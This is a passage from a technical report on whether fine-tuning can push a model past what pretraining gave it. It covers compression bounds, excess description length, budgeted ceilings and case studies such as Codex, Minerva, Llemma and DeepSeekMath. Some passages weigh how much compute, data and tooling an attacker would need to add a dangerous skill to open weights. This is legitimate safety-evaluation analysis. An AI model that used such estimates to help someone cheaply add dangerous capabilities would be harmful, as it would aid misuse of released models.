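The team compresses prompts and examples with the model itself, using arithmetic coding. This stores each token in about $-\log_2 P$ bits, where $P$ is the probability the model gave it, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits. The program's length also includes the Python script that runs everything, but not the standard software libraries it calls. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and adapters for the longest.

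Some of the programs are very short. Before adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Most of those bits are the script, which takes 2,832 bits for the method that stores examples and 3,704 for the methods that store prompts, so at most about 190 bytes hold information about the task. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3's English-to-French score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 22.6 to 34.4.

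Higher scores required longer programs. The larger Olmo 3 reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, levelled off only at $5\times10^{10}$ bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. This is the size of the entire model at 16 bits per parameter, so the program is a complete new set of weights. A much shorter program would probably do. Those weights came from fine-tuning on a dataset that compresses to about $3\times10^7$ bits, and a program that stored the dataset and repeated the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make much the same argument against earlier work that compressed a fine-tuning update to one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, that would be three billion bits, still a hundred times the size of the data.

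Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reply to critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues, and Lambert, had objected that accuracy keeps rising with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that each target score has its own complexity, so a model can need only a short program to reach 72% but a long one to reach 90%. Chen, Perin and colleagues had argued that mathematics needs more than superficial knowledge, because retraining the final matrix recovers only part of the gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained the final matrix of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and found that other programs were both shorter and more accurate. They see no reason to call knowledge superficial only when retraining that matrix can recover it.

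These replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis a matter of degree. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say there is no principled cutoff for a short program or a high score, and they decline to choose one. This leaves a curve of score against program length, which is more informative than a yes or no but harder to refute.

The main problem with using these bounds to test for a pretraining ceiling is that they are one-sided. Finding a program proves that it exists, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. The team also ran its methods on a copy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random weights, and the best program it found solved 1.1% of GSM8K, against 67.6% with the pretrained weights. Yet a much better program for the random copy exists, which overwrites the random weights with the pretrained ones. The search methods couldn't find it because producing it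 takes trillions of tokens of training.

Length also doesn't measure computing time. A short program can run for a year, making up practice problems, checking the answers and training on the results. The length doesn't include the effort of finding the program either, so for an adapter trained on 395,000 examples, it counts only the bits in the adapter's parameters. Someone judging whether a stranger has the resources to add a dangerous skill needs to know the amount of computation as well as the number of bits.

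Vergara-Browne and colleagues nonetheless suggest a use in safety. If a dangerous task is about as complex with the weights as without them, publishing the weights doesn't make it easier. But this comparison isn't yet possible, because nobody can estimate how complex a task is without the weights.

### How much information training adds

Excess description length measures what a training run added. Donoway and colleagues define it for supervised fine-tuning on $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct label $y_i$:

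$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

The loss $\ell$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. $\theta_{i-1}$ are the parameters just before training on example $i$, and $\theta^*$ are the parameters at the end of training. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on new examples.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model, the same training code and the same list of inputs. Only Alice has the labels. She sends them one at a time, encoded with the model's current predictions, and both train on each label before she sends the next. The sum in the formula is the total number of bits she sends, and Bob ends up with the same fine-tuned model as Alice. Some of those bits describe quirks of individual labels that training could not predict.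 The second term subtracts them, counting them as the bits still needed to encode $n$ new labels with the final model. The remainder is the information that went into the model and helps it with new cases.

Suppose the task is a quiz with four options per question, and the model starts at chance. Here are two made-up runs of five labels:

| Label | Probability of the correct answer, run A | Cost in bits, run A | Probability of the correct answer, run B | Cost in bits, run B |
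|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 5.5 | | 4.0 |

Suppose both final models need 0.5 bits per new label, or 2.5 bits for five. The excess description length is then $5.5-2.5=3.0$ bits for run A and $4.0-2.5=1.5$ bits for run B. The two models perform equally well at the start and at the end, so testing only at those points would show no difference between them. But run B needed half the information, as one would expect if its model already contained the material and training only had to indicate what the quiz was about. If the labels were random, each would take about 2 bits to encode during training, and each new label would take about 2 bits afterwards, so the excess would be $10-10=0$, however well the model had memorised the five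 answers.

A single example is often enough for elicitation because it can show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", which has several correct responses, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". One sample answer shows which kind the task calls for. Under elicitation, the information absorbed per example falls from the start. In a simplified model of teaching a skill with $K$ separate pieces, where each example shows one piece at random, it first rises, peaks after about $1.8K$ examples and then falls as repeats become common.

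The companion experiments in *Bits That Count* tested for this difference in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on simple stories. Donoway and colleagues report that the information per token fell steadily with more data for abilities a model already had, and rose at first for those it lacked. When the researchers shuffled the labels, it dropped to nearly zero. An adapter could take in roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter before it fell behind full fine-tuning when eliciting an existing ability, and more than 1 bit when teaching a new one.

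In the most convincing test, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured how it learned a task that depended on that skill. Learning the task had looked like teaching, but once the model had the skill, it looked like elicitation and took 10 to 100 times less information. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled what the model already knew. It also suggests that material included late in pretraining can make a related skill much easier for anyone to add later.

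Still, excess description length depends on the training procedure. Runs A and B could come from a model that lacked the skill and one that had it, or from one model trained at two learning rates, so comparisons are fair only if the procedure stays the same. Learning a required answer format can also look like learning the skill, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer. The measure averages over the test distribution, so a rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of inputs adds only 0.05 bits per example, which is a problem if the rare inputs are the dangerous ones.

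The theory covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, and it describes a training run that has already happened. It can help classify a gain as elicitation or teaching, but it doesn't show how large a gain was possible. Donoway and colleagues list as an open question whether the trend in excess description length could predict the highest score a model can reach.

### What a model can reach on a budget

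Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from what fine-tuning does to the probabilities of possible answers. Much reinforcement learning maximises a reward $R$ but adds a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. If $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best possible result of such training is

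$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

Reweighting can produce large and sudden gains. Suppose a base model gives one correct answer for every 1,000 wrong ones, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At $\beta=0.2$, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^5\approx148$, and the trained model is right about 13% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, and the model is right about 96% of the time. Its benchmark score would rise sharply even though training only reweighted answers that the base model could already give.

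In the formula, an answer with probability zero stays at zero. But a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so if "possible" meant "not zero", every skill would count as present. Li and Liu therefore define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with finite budgets for sampling, search and optimisation and a limit on how far it may move from the base. Elicitation makes behaviours within this set more reliable, while creation changes the set.

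They describe it as a diagnostic concept with no unique estimator, and give no formula for its boundary. A simple version that considers only sampling would be

$$A_k(x)=\{\,b:\;1-(1-p_0(b\mid x))^k\geq c\,\},$$

which contains every behaviour $b$ that has at least a chance $c$ of appearing in $k$ attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a cutoff of this kind to sort problems. It classes a problem as out of reach if the base model would have a chance of at most 40% of solving it in 256 attempts, which corresponds to about 0.2% per attempt. The paper says plainly that its thresholds "are not fundamental constants". Blind guessing among 500 possible answers would have almost exactly the same success rate, so the cutoff again relies on a task where guessing doesn't work.

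Li and Liu add to pass@k a distinction between rare behaviours and those behind a barrier. Rare behaviours turn up with enough samples, but those behind a barrier require a long sequence of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. For example, if a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so a test with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly find no successes. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, even though the base model already got every step right some of the time.

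Li and Liu say that crossing such a barrier requires changing how the model arrives at its attempts, for example through a search that retains promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. They count this as creation when it makes new behaviour reachable, though someone who counts steps could equally call it elicitation. Li and Liu hold that a behaviour truly outside the base model's support instead needs new information or a different learning process, and that "unsupported" does not mean permanently impossible.

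Their paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and its definition leaves unclear whether the budget for optimisation includes ordinary fine-tuning. If it does, everything that fine-tuning within the budget can achieve was already accessible, so none of it counts as creation. If it doesn't, the same gain may count as creation for someone who can draw 100 samples and as elicitation for someone who can draw 100,000. The dependence on a budget is still worth keeping, because for an open-weight model the question is who could reach which capabilities, and with what resources.

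### A ceiling for a stated budget

A pretraining ceiling needs a fine-tuning budget to be meaningful, because enough fine-tuning amounts to building a new model. An early result suggests that this can happen with ordinary amounts of data. Chen, Tworek and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens of computer code and were surprised to find that starting from a pretrained GPT model didn't improve the results, though it made training converge faster. A similar limit applies to task complexity, which is measured by program length. A program can ignore the model's weights, so a long enough program can reach any achievable score without the base model. A ceiling defined without a budget would therefore reflect the network's size and design much more than its pretraining.

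A testable ceiling has to specify what the person doing the fine-tuning can use. From here on, the pretraining ceiling of a base model $\theta_0$ on a task $T$ is

$$S^*(\theta_0,T,B)=\max_{F\in\mathcal{F}(B)}\mathrm{score}_T\big(F(\theta_0)\big),\qquad B=(C,D,U,k),$$

where $\mathcal{F}(B)$ contains every fine-tuning procedure that fits the budget $B$. The score depends on the following:

- The **base model** is one particular checkpoint. For Olmo 3, the weights after the broad first stage and the published "base" weights would have different ceilings.
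- The **task** includes the test problems and the rule for scoring them, which should leave little room for guessing.
- The **fine-tuning compute** $C$ is all the computation spent after the base model, including the model's own practice attempts and any failed runs. Dividing it by the pretraining computation gives the compute ratio.
- The **data** $D$ are the texts, examples and checkable problems available for training. The budget must state whether they may include answers from a stronger model, since these carry the results of computation that $C$ leaves out.
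- The **tools** $U$ are whatever the model may use during training and testing, such as a search engine or a program that runs its code.
- The **attempts** $k$ are the number of tries per problem at test time, together with the method of choosing between them.

The last condition can change a result considerably. Chen, Tworek and colleagues had a version of Codex write 100 programs for each problem, and at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, without running any tests, they solved 44.5%. An attacker who has to trust a single answer therefore gets something nearer 44.5% than the 77.5% available to one who can easily check answers.

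A full claim might be that this base model can't score above 60% on a particular benchmark, with a Python interpreter and one attempt per problem, if fine-tuning uses at most 1% of its pretraining compute and any public text but no answers from stronger models. One successful run within these limits would refute the claim. Failed runs can't prove it, because an untried method might do better, but they are stronger evidence when the methods tried are more varied and competent. Allowing more resources can never lower the ceiling, because a run doesn't have to use them all.

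Vergara-Browne and colleagues got at most 58.4% on GSM8K from SmolLM3's weights after the first stage of pretraining. SmolLM3's developers had continued from the same weights with trillions more tokens and their own fine-tuning, and their final model reached 82.8%. Their data included questions based on GSM8K's training set, so the gain may overstate the general improvement in mathematics. Even so, 58.4% was clearly only a plateau for the smaller training budget.

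The definition also lets us measure what pretraining contributes, by training a copy of the network from random weights with the same budget and comparing the scores. By that measure, pretraining raised the smaller Olmo 3's GSM8K score by more than 66 points, but for the Codex models it only sped up training.

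## How much did further training on code and mathematics add in Codex, Minerva and Llemma?

Between 2021 and 2023, three teams continued pretraining existing language models on large amounts of code or mathematics. The smallest of these runs used 26 billion tokens, compared with about 750,000 in LIMA's fine-tuning data. If pretraining sets a low limit on what later training can add, runs this large should reach it.

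### Three models and their budgets

For OpenAI's Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code, using Python files from 54 million public repositories. They tested the models on HumanEval, 164 short programming tasks with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. They wrote the tasks by hand because public code already contains solutions to many existing exercises. With one attempt per task, the 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 model solved none and Codex solved 28.8%.

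Google applied the same idea to mathematics with Minerva. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team further trained PaLM, a general language model, at three sizes. They used 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing formulas, none of it in PaLM's pretraining data, and mixed in 5% general text from that pretraining data. Their main test was MATH, a collection of school competition problems.

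Llemma was an open counterpart to Minerva. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, then trained it on 500 billion more, mostly code, to make Code Llama (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, *Code Llama*, 2023). *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) continued training Code Llama on Proof-Pile-2, a 55-billion-token collection of papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. Llemma's two training runs took 23,000 and 47,000 chip-hours, or roughly $46,000 and $94,000 at $2 an hour.

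| Model | Starting model | New tokens | Earlier tokens | Compute ratio | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B | GPT-3 12B | 100 billion | 300 billion | 33% | HumanEval | 0% | 28.8% |
| Minerva 8B | PaLM 8B | 164 billion | 780 billion | 21% | MATH | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| Minerva 62B | PaLM 62B | 109 billion | 780 billion | 14% | MATH | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Minerva 540B | PaLM 540B | 26 billion | 780 billion | 3.3% | MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% |
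| Llemma 7B | Code Llama 7B | 200 billion | 2.5 trillion | 8% | MATH | 4.5% | 18.0% |
| Llemma 34B | Code Llama 34B | 50 billion | 2.5 trillion | 2% | MATH | 12.2% | 25.0% |

Each ratio is the new tokens divided by the earlier ones. For Codex that is 100/300, because OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Chen and colleagues say fine-tuning took a "similar" amount of computation to the original training, so a third may be too low.

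The Minerva ratios are less certain because Lewkowycz and colleagues don't give a pretraining total, and 780 billion tokens is the figure usually quoted for PaLM. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts Minerva's fine-tuning below 10% of the training computation. By the token counts used here, that is true only of the largest model. For Llemma, the earlier tokens are Llama 2's 2 trillion plus Code Llama's 500 billion. Counting only Llama 2 as the base model would make the smaller Llemma's ratio 700 billion to 2 trillion, or 35%.

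The gains are large for every model, but they don't follow the ratios. Minerva 540B had the smallest ratio of the three Minerva models and gained the most points. Minerva 8B scored 14.1%, compared with 8.8% for PaLM 540B without further training, even though its pretraining and fine-tuning together took about a fiftieth of the computation used to train PaLM 540B. Anyone who judged a small model by what a much larger general model could do would have badly underestimated what training on mathematical text could achieve.

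Copied answers don't seem to explain the gains. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 problems that Minerva 62B answered correctly with the most confidence, searched the mathematical web pages for them and found no matches. When they reworded 20 problems or changed the numbers, accuracy did not clearly drop. Azerbayev and colleagues found that about 7% of MATH test questions shared a run of text with Llemma's training data. But the larger Llemma was no better on those questions overall, and on the hardest level it solved 6.1% of them, compared with 6.4% of the rest.

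### Was the skill missing or only unreliable?

Of the three models, Codex provides the strongest evidence that further training added a new skill. Chen and colleagues found that GPT models with up to roughly 2.7 billion parameters solved close to 0% of problems even with 100 attempts at each, while a 2.5-billion-parameter Codex solved 59.5%. Lucky guesses can't account for much of this difference on a programming test.

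GPT-3 could already write simple programs from a description, though, and Chen and colleagues started the project after noticing this. The GPT models probably scored near zero because they had seen too little code in pretraining. GPT-Neo's pretraining text was 8% code from GitHub, and its 2.7-billion-parameter version solved 6.4% of HumanEval problems in one attempt and 21.4% when given 100 attempts. A modest share of code in pretraining was enough to lift the score above near zero, although the model still failed most problems. Codex's further training therefore filled a specific gap in its base model's pretraining text.

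Code Llama gives a better view of this difference, because Rozière and colleagues tested the model before and after training with both one attempt and 100. The scores are for HumanEval:

| Size | Llama 2, one attempt | Code Llama, one attempt | Llama 2, 100 attempts | Code Llama, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 12.2% | 33.5% | 44.4% | 85.9% |
| 13B | 20.1% | 36.0% | 61.2% | 89.8% |
| 34B | 22.6% | 48.8% | 79.5% | 93.0% |
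| 70B | 30.5% | 53.0% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

The largest Llama 2 could already solve 87% of the problems within 100 attempts. Its improvement from 30.5% to 53.0% on a single attempt could therefore come mostly from elicitation, meaning that training made occasional successes more frequent. That explanation is much weaker for the smallest model. For at least 41.5% of the problems, it found no solution in 100 attempts before the training but did afterwards. At every size, the share of problems still unsolved after 100 attempts fell by two-thirds to three-quarters.

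This doesn't prove that the smaller models learned something entirely new, because the table would look much the same if a success rate had only risen from one in 10,000 to one in 50. But the extra training clearly did more than make the model choose its best existing answer more often. Llama 2 7B's score at 100 attempts would have been too low a ceiling by a factor of nearly two. The compute ratio was 25% for the three smaller models and 50% for the largest, which Meta trained on a trillion extra tokens.

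Continued pretraining on general mathematical text, which turned PaLM 8B into Minerva 8B, raised its score on MATH from 1.5% to 14.1% without any training on MATH's own problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 8B directly on MATH's training problems, using three kinds of prompt, and the best result was 5.6%. If PaLM had already known the mathematics and lacked only the right style of answer, training it on these worked solutions should have brought the ability out. Fine-tuning Minerva 8B on the same problems gave no further improvement.

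So a short round of supervised fine-tuning could produce less than a third of the gain. The rest looks more like ability that the extra training added, although a better way of eliciting ability, such as reinforcement learning, might have drawn more out of PaLM. Sampling many answers per problem from PaLM would have helped to check this, but the paper reports repeated sampling only for Minerva. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva got 27.6% of MATH right with one answer per problem, and 43.4% when it gave 256 answers and the most common was taken. At least one of the 256 was right for 84.5% of the problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked some of these successes by hand and estimated that over 68% had a sound solution. After the extra training, then, Minerva could solve many problems only some of the time, which further fine-tuning could work on.

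The gains were also uneven. On GSM8K's simpler word problems, Minerva 540B scored 58.8%, only slightly above PaLM 540B's 56.5%, while its MATH score was nearly four times PaLM's. The new text seems to have helped most with the kind of formal mathematics it contained. We would expect this if the training added knowledge and technique, since a general improvement in how the model laid out its answers should have helped on both tests.

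Some of Llemma's improvement came from giving a valid answer more often. Azerbayev and colleagues included 32 multiple-choice questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Code Llama 7B got 3 right, fewer than the 8 or so expected from blind guessing, largely because it often failed to finish its reasoning with a valid answer. Llemma 7B got 17. Guessing a valid answer to every question would have produced the first few points of that gain without any mathematics.

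The results with a Python interpreter are more revealing, because they show how much depends on the tools allowed:

| Model | MATH, written reasoning | MATH, with Python | GSM8K, written reasoning | GSM8K, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 4.5% | 17.2% | 10.5% | 27.1% |
| Llemma 7B | 18.0% | 21.5% | 36.4% | 40.1% |
| Code Llama 34B | 12.2% | 23.5% | 29.6% | 52.7% |
| Llemma 34B | 25.0% | 27.1% | 51.5% | 62.6% |

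With Python, Code Llama 7B solved nearly as many MATH problems as Llemma 7B did by reasoning in words, so it could often work out what to calculate if a program did the calculation. When both models use Python, Llemma's advantage on MATH falls from 13.5 points to 4.3 at the smaller size and from 12.8 to 3.6 at the larger. Continued pretraining therefore added a real ability to do mathematics unaided, but it added much less to what someone with an interpreter could get done, and an attacker would normally have an interpreter.

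Luck and answer format affect results on formal proofs even less, because a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. On a benchmark of competition and undergraduate theorems, Llemma proved 3 to 6 percentage points more than Code Llama, depending on model size and proof language. These gains are modest, but the training data included only about 1.5 billion tokens of formal mathematics.

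### How much the starting model matters

Starting from GPT-3 only sped up Codex's training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the code dataset may have been so large that the earlier training no longer mattered. If so, Codex was limited by its size and the code it was trained on, not by GPT-3's pretraining. After fine-tuning, the loss on unseen code was proportional to $N^{-0.13}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so each doubling of the model's size cut the loss by about 9%.

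Later work on transfer (how far training on one kind of text helps with another) suggests why a head start might fade. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the loss after $p$ tokens of pretraining and $f$ tokens of fine-tuning with

$$L(p,f)=\left(A\,p^{-\alpha}+G\right)f^{-\beta}+E.$$

$A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. $G$, the transfer gap, is the part of the disadvantage that no amount of pretraining on the original text removes, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of data removes. More pretraining makes the bracket smaller, but the bracket is multiplied by $f^{-\beta}$, which shrinks as fine-tuning continues, so models with different amounts of pretraining all approach the same $E$. Under this formula, pretraining affects how much fine-tuning data a model needs to reach a given loss, but doesn't change the loss that fine-tuning approaches.

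In practice, training stops well before that limit. Rozière and colleagues repeated the comparison by training a 7-billion-parameter model from random weights on Code Llama's data. By the end, its loss only matched what Code Llama had reached about halfway through, with 240 billion fewer tokens, and this gap in tokens was still growing. That fits the formula, in which a model with less pretraining needs a fixed multiple of the fine-tuning data to catch up, in this case about two.

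The Codex result therefore doesn't hold for every model. Llama 2's pretraining had included 80 billion tokens of code, which gave it a bigger head start than GPT-3 had. That is only a third of the 240 billion tokens the pretraining saved, so general text probably helped as well. Pretraining might also harm later performance. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), which studied the step from English text to Python, calls this "ossification".

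Although these results disagree, neither experiment found a score that a model trained from scratch could pass but the pretrained model couldn't. Pretraining on related text reduced the training needed to reach a given score, by a factor of about two for Code Llama. Whether this creates a practical ceiling depends on whether the person fine-tuning the model can do the extra training.

### The effect of the training text

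The comparisons so far all involve different models and different data. In a more controlled experiment, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, took one general model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained separate copies of it on four mathematical collections, for 150 billion tokens each. They also continued training one copy on general text:

| Further training | Size of collection | GSM8K | MATH |
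|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| General text, 400 billion tokens | – | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| MathPile, 150 billion tokens | 8.9 billion | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| OpenWebMath, 150 billion tokens | 13.6 billion | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2, 150 billion tokens | 51.9 billion | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus, 150 billion tokens | 120.2 billion | 23.8% | 13.6% |

The general text made almost no difference, even with more than twice as many tokens, so extra training alone can't explain the gains from the best collections. The model was capable of scoring at least four times as high on MATH as it did after training on MathPile. A team that had tried only MathPile would have used just as much computation and wrongly concluded that the model's ceiling was about 3%.

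MathPile consists mainly of scientific papers, which Shao and colleagues found did not notably improve performance in mathematics. It is also so small that the model must have trained on it about 17 times, and this repetition may partly explain the poor result. A failed attempt at continued pretraining is weak evidence of a ceiling unless the team had good data. The DeepSeekMath Corpus came from ordinary web pages, collected by a method that outsiders could also use. Shao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise mathematical pages, ran it over a public archive of the web, added examples from sites it had partly missed, and repeated the process four times.

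Their main model applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter coding model, using 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from the new corpus. It scored 36.2% on MATH, twice Llemma 7B's score and slightly above that of Minerva 540B, which has 77 times as many parameters. The better starting model may explain some of the improvement over Llemma, but Llemma's 18% was clearly not the limit for a model of that size. Supervised fine-tuning on 776,000 examples then raised the score to 46.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.7%. These gains show that Minerva 8B's failure to improve after brief supervised training was not a sign of a ceiling either.

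### Later domain models

By late 2024, general models already had much of the ability that these specialised runs had added. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives a MATH score of 66.8% for its 72-billion-parameter base model. This is 15.7 points above the general model Qwen2-72B, which implies a score of 51.1% for Qwen2-72B. PaLM 540B had scored 8.8% two years earlier. Developers now include a lot of mathematics and code in pretraining itself, as in the middle stage of Olmo 3, so specialised training has less left to add.

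The Qwen team also used an earlier mathematical model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to write some of the new training text, so the gain isn't directly comparable with Minerva's or Llemma's.

Composer 2, a programming model from the code-editor company Cursor, is a well-documented recent case. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token. Cursor continued pretraining it on mostly code, added a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

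| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | – | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, who work in the same software environment that Cursor used for the reinforcement learning. A large gain there may partly reflect practice with that environment. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests models on fixing bugs in public projects, the improvement is 8.6 points by Cursor's measurement but only 0.7 over the score Moonshot had obtained with its own setup. On Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, the gain is clear by either comparison. So even a model that had already learned a great deal about programming could improve substantially with more training.

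Cursor's published scores don't separate the effect of continued pretraining from that of reinforcement learning. To study how the two are connected, the company ran a smaller experiment in which copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B received small, medium or large amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same supervised data and identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. At least over that range, the score reached through reinforcement learning depended on how much pretraining came before it, and that pretraining could be added after the original run had ended.

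## Can later training supply knowledge that pretraining left out?

Facts are easier to study than skills. A skill such as algebra can grow out of other skills, so it is hard to say whether a base model already had it. But a model can't work out where a particular person was born by reasoning, so if the base model never read it, a correct answer must come from later training or from luck. To test whether later training can supply missing knowledge, some researchers add new facts to a finished base model. Others remove a whole subject from the pretraining text and then measure how much fine-tuning the model needs to learn it.

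### Adding facts one question at a time

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S base model on short questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To establish what the model already knew, they first gave it each question with ten different sets of example questions. Each time, they collected its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the facts. For another 24%, the model's most probable answer was right all ten times.

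They then trained copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on test questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it answered every training question correctly, known or unknown.

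So fine-tuning did add facts, but it damaged others. The test questions covered facts that were not in the training data, which means they measured how well the model could still use what it had learned in pretraining. If $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, test accuracy in percent was close to

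$$36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Learning a new fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a familiar one raised it. When the training data contained only unknown facts, test accuracy fell from a peak of 37.5% to 25.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy on facts that the base model had always got right fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The model still answered every question, so more of its answers were false.

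Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early or leaving out the unknown facts. Both precautions protect the old knowledge by giving up most of the new. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tries to keep both the old and the new knowledge through self-distillation, in which a copy of the model saved after the first pass acts as a teacher for the rest of the training.

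Gekhman and colleagues read their results as support for the view that models get their facts from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts. The slow learning fits that view. But their fine-tuning data presented each fact only as one question with a short answer, repeated up to 50 times. In pretraining data, a well-known fact appears in many different sentences. The experiment doesn't show whether new facts are hard to learn after pretraining or just hard to learn from a single wording.

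### Why a fact needs several wordings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, isolated the effect of wording by controlling everything their models read. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had already read about everyone, so they only had to learn how to answer questions during fine-tuning.

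When the pretraining text had only one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, the models could reproduce the biographies but after fine-tuning could answer almost none of the questions about the second half of the people. A larger model, longer pretraining and other fine-tuning settings didn't help. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose sharply when the pretraining text included several differently worded biographies of each person or varied the order of the sentences.

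To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts off the models' internal signals. The classifiers could read a person's details from the name alone when the biographies had varied in order and wording, but not when they hadn't. Suppose every biography gives the birth date, then the birth city, then the university. A model can learn to predict the university from all the words before it without connecting it to the name in particular, so a question that contains only the name fails to bring up the answer. If the order and wording vary, the name is the most dependable clue, and the model learns to store the fact with it.

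The timing of the questions also mattered. When the team mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though it had seen only one biography of each person. Raghavendra and colleagues found something similar in a real language model, which learned recent news events better if it had first been trained to answer questions.

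A base model can therefore contain a fact that ordinary fine-tuning can't bring out, so fine-tuning is not a complete test of what a model has stored. This is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it seems, because the fine-tuning data never included the missing facts, and someone who had the biographies could have trained the model again on reworded versions of them. Real base models also start from a better position than these did, because they have already been trained on varied text about many people. Allen-Zhu and Li found that including several biographies for some people improved answers about people who had only one.

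### Rewriting a small library

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used varied wording to try to teach a finished base model, Llama 3 8B, the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. The smallest collection among the earlier continued-pretraining projects listed in the paper was about 10,000 times larger. The test consisted of 4,609 multiple-choice questions that each named the article and its author but did not supply the text.

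Continued pretraining on the articles themselves was ineffective. Training on another model's repeated paraphrases of them helped somewhat, but each additional round of paraphrases added less. Yang and colleagues think this is because the paraphrases are too alike. Rewording a textbook doesn't give a student of linear algebra the variety found in lecture notes, worked examples and online discussions, which approach the same idea from different directions.

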